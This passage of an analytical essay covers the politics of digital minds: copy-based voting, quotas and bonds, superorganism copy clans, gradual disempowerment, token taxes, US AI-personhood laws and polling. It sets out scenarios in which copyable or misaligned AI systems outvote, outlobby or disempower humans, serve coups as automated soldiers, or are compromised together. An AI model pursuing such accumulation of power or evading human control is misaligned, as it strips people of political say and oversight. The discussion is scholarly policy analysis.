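| 10 | 40 years | 1.6 years | 16 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 years | 164 years | 1,600 |

A digital lobbyist running at ten times human speed would have 20 subjective months to study a draft regulation that human citizens had two months to study. Human officials could use fast AI advisers, but they would still have to decide which advice to trust. Digital voters who wanted an election every four subjective years would also need one about every five calendar months, which few humans would accept.

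In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) draw a stronger conclusion from the last column. If upheavals come as often in digital time as they historically have in calendar time, no human could expect to live through them all with property and rights intact. If each upheaval carries a 10% chance of losing everything, a person has an 84% chance of avoiding that loss over a lifetime at normal speed and a 19% chance at a speed-up of 10. They conclude that human security would require extremely stable peace and legal protection. The argument probably exaggerates the danger at first, since wars also depend on factories and troop movements, which don't speed up just because planners think faster. It would apply better to changes inside computers, such as rewriting the rules of a digital market.

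### Claims to income as well as votes

Shulman and Bostrom's 2020 paper is mainly about what humans would owe digital minds. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human can. They list nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Three follow from the hardware forecasts: copies are quick to make, each may become cheaper to maintain than a human body, and a fast mind experiences more in a year. Others depend on design. Engineers could build minds that feel pleasure more often or more intensely than people do, or that have wishes that are easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom also consider "super-patients", whose interests would count for more than a human's because of higher moral status, but they acknowledge that this idea is controversial.

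Ordinary principles of fairness would then cause trouble. Suppose a country pays a basic income of $30,000 to each of 300 million people, for a total of $9 trillion. If 2.7 billion digital minds also qualify and the total stays the same, an equal payment falls to $3,000, too little for a person in a rich country to live on. It would also be too little for a digital mind that runs on one chip, since renting a chip now costs about $17,500 a year. But if a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, $3,000 would be enough for the digital mind after about seven years. The digital minds could then live on a payment that left people destitute, and with nine tenths of the votes they could block any attempt to change it.

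An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper confuses two claims. A super-beneficiary is supposed to be an individual who benefits more from resources than any human does, but the paper's first reason for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds would be numerous. This is a fair criticism of the moral argument, but it makes little difference to the political one, because a large enough group can outvote humans even if each member benefits from resources only as much as a person does.

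Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. By their reckoning, total welfare would be almost as high as if digital minds got everything, and humans would still be very rich because the economy would be so much larger. But humans with 0.01% of output would be as well off as today only after the economy had grown 10,000-fold, which would take 20 years even if it doubled every 18 months. Their 2023 paper suggests that humanity might instead control about 10% of resources, in which case tenfold growth would be enough.

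### Rules for minds that can copy themselves

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* argues that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds. Shulman and Bostrom judge whether a rule is fair by asking whether humans would accept it for themselves. If a machine could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, they argue, countries would limit births, because otherwise the parents who used it most would bankrupt the welfare system.

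Governments could therefore set a quota of permits for new minds, which would protect both the electorate and public budgets. Operators could evade it by making copies in secret, at least if each mind needed only a few chips. Bostrom and Shulman would let governments inspect private computers, perhaps using a digital inspector that reports crimes and then erases its memory of everything else. Secret copies are more useful for labour than for politics, because a voter has to register. Anyone who wanted extra votes would do better to make the copies in a country without quotas and then apply for citizenship for them.

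Another proposal would make a person and all their copies share one vote, so that nobody gains voting power by copying themselves. Someone with 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each copy. But copies diverge, and after 20 years a thousand people with different jobs and opinions might still share one vote. A company could also get around the rule by training new minds instead of copying existing ones, or by altering copies until nobody could trace their origin.

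The lineage rule is in tension with a principle that both papers discuss, that two minds with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status however they came to exist. Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. They suggest, for example, that copies made by illegal mass replication might get less political power than similar minds, so that nobody has a reason to make such copies.

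A bond would require the creator of a new mind to set aside enough money to meet its needs. If those needs cost $17,500 a year and the money earns 5%, the bond would be $350,000 per mind, or about $790 billion for the 2.25 million voters in the close election. This would protect taxpayers, and it would keep the mind from being switched off when it can't pay its rent. It would protect democracy less, because a creator could still buy votes, at a price that falls with the cost of computing. A creator might also borrow the money and make the new mind repay it. A cheaper barrier would be to let minds vote only after running continuously for a year, which would raise the cost of the same voters from $108 million to about $39 billion.

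Countries could also fix each group's share of power in advance, as the US Senate does for states by giving Wyoming as many seats as California. A legislature might have one chamber elected by humans and another by digital minds, with both needed to pass a law. Digital minds could then never outvote humans by making more copies, which makes this the strongest of these rules. But one group of copies could still take over the digital chamber, so that chamber would still need a lineage rule. People would also disagree about which chamber uploaded people belonged in, and if uploads voted with the humans, copying would affect the human chamber's elections too. Digital minds could also try to win over human voters instead of outnumbering them.

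To protect humans over the long term, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold human rights and will design their successors to want the same. This would keep humans safe without denying anyone a vote, but the minds' designers would be choosing the politics of most of the electorate. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether consent means much when someone has engineered it, and compare the practice to genetically engineering children to have particular loyalties.

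*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, posted on LessWrong, criticizes the list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if it only had to update the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The criticism is partly justified, because every rule above except the reserved human chamber needs an official count of digital minds, and nobody has settled how to count individuals when one model serves many users.

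### Whether copies would act together

The voting problem is worse if copies agree with one another. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that copies of one emulation could form a "superorganism", a group whose members are each willing to be deleted for its shared aims.

First, such a group would be more productive. It could save an emulation when it is most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. It could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the one that learned best, and delete the rest. Emulations that wanted to survive would resist both practices.

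Second, the group could stay loyal. Its managers could test copies exhaustively in staged situations, pick a saved state with the right motives, and reset the copies to that state before experience changed their minds. Some people might accept this treatment. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Someone who holds that view might regard deletion as losing a day's memories.

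Third, competition would spread the arrangement. If wages barely cover hardware rent, a group with even a modest advantage can outbid everyone else for chips.

Shulman expects large effects on institutions:

- **Firms.** A company made of loyal copies could sell an improved emulation's work without fearing that the copies would reproduce without permission and drive down their own wages. It would depend less on patents and copyright.
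- **Armies.** Suppose a first strike would destroy an enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Ordinary people would be horrified at the prospect, whereas a superorganism could regard the losses as routine deletions and rebuild afterwards.
- **States.** A government could staff its police with copies of one trusted mind, up to one for every other resident. They could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship equally well.
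- **Treaties.** Two rival states could send joint inspection teams everywhere, made up of copies from both sides, and reset the inspectors regularly so that they carried no secrets home.

The military example leaves out the hardware. Weapons that killed 90% of a digital population would probably destroy its chips, and growing back tenfold would take two and a half years at the current rate of chip production, assuming the factories survive. The police example is closer to feasible than it looks. At Epoch AI's ratio, one chip supports almost five AI workers around the clock, so assigning an AI watcher to each of the 340 million people in the United States would take about 70 million chips, less than twice the number that should be running at the end of 2026.

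Hanson disagrees in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He notes that in both biology and business, values are shared closely within a single brain or team, but much less within a species or nation. Copies that always return to one saved state can't accumulate different skills, and nobody knows how to merge a thousand specialists back into one mind. Property rights and contracts already bring most of the gains from cooperation more cheaply. An emulation could agree before being copied that each copy would end when it could no longer earn enough to cover its costs. Hanson concedes that workers copied from one highly trained emulation would coordinate a bit better than strangers, but sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

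*The Age of Em* calls a group with this limited cohesion a copy clan, meaning all the copies of one original person. Members trust their clan much as people trust their families. Hanson's estimate of 1,000 useful originals would suggest about 1,000 clans. If these clans were equal in size and made up the whole population, each would have 0.1% of the votes and would need hundreds of allies for a majority. Clans would threaten democracy mainly if a few became much larger than the rest.

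Current AI systems fit Shulman's description better than Hanson's in that each new conversation usually starts from the same saved model, so the copies have little chance to drift apart. Bostrom and Shulman add that AIs whose goals don't refer to themselves can be copied to produce a population that wants the same things. But identical minds also share the same weaknesses, so an attacker could experiment on one stolen copy until some argument or trick worked, then use the same one on the entire clan. A government whose police were all copies of one mind would risk having all of them compromised at once.

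### Minds without rights

If digital minds can't vote or own anything, their numbers add to the power of the people who control them. In late 2026, OpenAI's chips could run an estimated 17 to 38 million AI workers on the tasks AI can do, comparable to the workforce of Spain or Britain. OpenAI rents out most of that labour, so customers decide what it does from day to day, but the company decides which models they can use and on what terms. Five developers hold almost half of all working AI chips, so this kind of power is already concentrated.

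Owners of digital minds could lobby with far more staff than any public interest group. Shiller points out that if people spend hours a day talking to digital friends, the makers of those friends could gain considerable influence over what people believe. A ruler with automated soldiers would also no longer need human soldiers to obey orders. To prevent coups, Bostrom and Shulman want several parts of society to share control of any AI police or military force.

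The wider argument is called "gradual disempowerment", after a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) summarises the political part, which is that governments respond to citizens largely because they need them as workers and taxpayers. Once AI does most of the work, a state can fund itself with taxes from AI companies and has less reason to care what citizens want, even if nobody has planned to take power from them.

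The paper compares such governments to rentier states, which rely on oil revenue, and names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state distributes much of the oil money. Those two countries better support the narrower claim that a government can pay its citizens well and still give them little say over who rules if it doesn't need their taxes. Norway is contrary evidence, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and it remained one.

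*Position* proposes an early tax on the tokens that AI systems process, before governments lose the incentive to impose one. A tax of $1 per million tokens on OpenAI's estimated output in late 2026 would raise $17 to $38 billion a year. That is less than 1% of what the US government collects in income and payroll taxes, so it still depends overwhelmingly on people for revenue.

The most detailed reply to the 2025 paper is a set of notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. It accepts that wages would disappear but argues that people would still own the capital and could tax any income AIs earned. People with money would also decide which culture AI produced, because they would be paying for it. Unless AI systems were misaligned (pursuing aims their operators didn't want), the leaders of governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control,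 and these leaders would be few enough to agree on a remedy. The notes therefore predict that power would end up with a small group of people. They rate this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, as about ten times more likely than an outcome in which well-aligned AI leaves everyone powerless.

That is convincing about who would lose last, but it is little comfort to everyone else. Most people own little capital, and a fund that tracks today's companies might miss the ones that grow fastest. The power to tax AI income belongs to the state, which would need its citizens less. This is a real route to concentrated power, even according to the notes.

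They also suggest that gradual problems leave time to respond, possibly with AI's help. That time is useful only while voters can still make governments act, which is a reason to settle taxes and ownership early. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises the scenarios, because they combine steady progress in AI with the steady erosion of human control. If institutions decayed badly enough, they might also become unable to build power stations and chip factories, and the growth in digital labour would stall.

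### Current law and public opinion

AI systems are not legal persons anywhere in the United States, and four states have passed laws to keep it that way. Idaho passed its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee's law dates to 23 April 2026, according to the law firm Orrick, and the legislation tracker FastDemocracy records votes of 26 to 6 and 93 to 2. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) explains the bill by citing attempts in Wyoming and abroad to run AI systems for public office.

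AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022. The early ones dealt mainly with rivers and animals and mentioned AI in passing. Newer ones go further:

| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Denies AI personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio | Declares that no AI system is conscious or self-aware | Pending in June 2026 |
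| Missouri | Declares AI "non-sentient" and bars it from marrying | Pending in June 2026 |
| Wisconsin | Would have barred AI from marriage and all other legal rights | Introduced, not enacted |
| Kentucky | Denies AI personhood and its use as a shield from criminal liability | Announced in September 2026 |

According to the official summary of the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, the declaration applies for all purposes of state law. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that the Kentucky bill's sponsor is a Democrat, so the idea isn't confined to one party.

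The Regulatory Review objects that none of the bills it examined has an expiry date or requires legislators to revisit the issue as the science changes. It cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, has challenged Utah's law in court.

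AI Frontiers acknowledges the danger that one company could create a huge number of digital voters by copying, but would withhold only specific rights, such as voting. It cites the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's argument that an AI able to own property would have something to lose, so courts could fine it for breaking the law. Copying weakens this argument because an AI facing a fine could pass its money to another copy, and a group that replaces its members freely has little reason to fear one member's punishment. Bostrom and Shulman suggest penalising such a group's shared goals or its creators instead.

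Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, would deny AI any form of personhood and require a human to control every AI system. They warn that companies run entirely by machines could give AI rights indirectly, and report that Delaware is exploring a type of company with an AI agent as its only member. A company can't vote, but American companies can own property, hire lobbyists and spend unlimited sums on independent election advertising. An AI that could found companies as easily as it copied itself might not need a vote to gain political power.

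The public is firmly on the side of restriction. In nationally representative US surveys reported in December 2026 by Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), 69% supported a ban on creating sentient AI and 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans. Sympathy has declined since the first survey:

| View | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
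| Supports welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
| Some current AIs are sentient | 18% | 17% |

Belief that AI is sentient has barely changed, so something else must explain the loss of sympathy. Growing fear may be one cause, since people in the same surveys had become more worried about harm to themselves and to future generations. Gault (2026), in *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, also reports that people dislike AI more as they interact with it more.

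These answers may be a poor guide to how people would treat an emulation. One respondent described AI as "something that is not human", but few people would say that of an emulation of their dead parent that still remembered their childhood. Tennessee's law does not distinguish emulations from other AI. Its definition of a person excludes any software program, so on a plain reading a Tennessean who was uploaded would lose the right to vote and to own the savings that paid for the chips.
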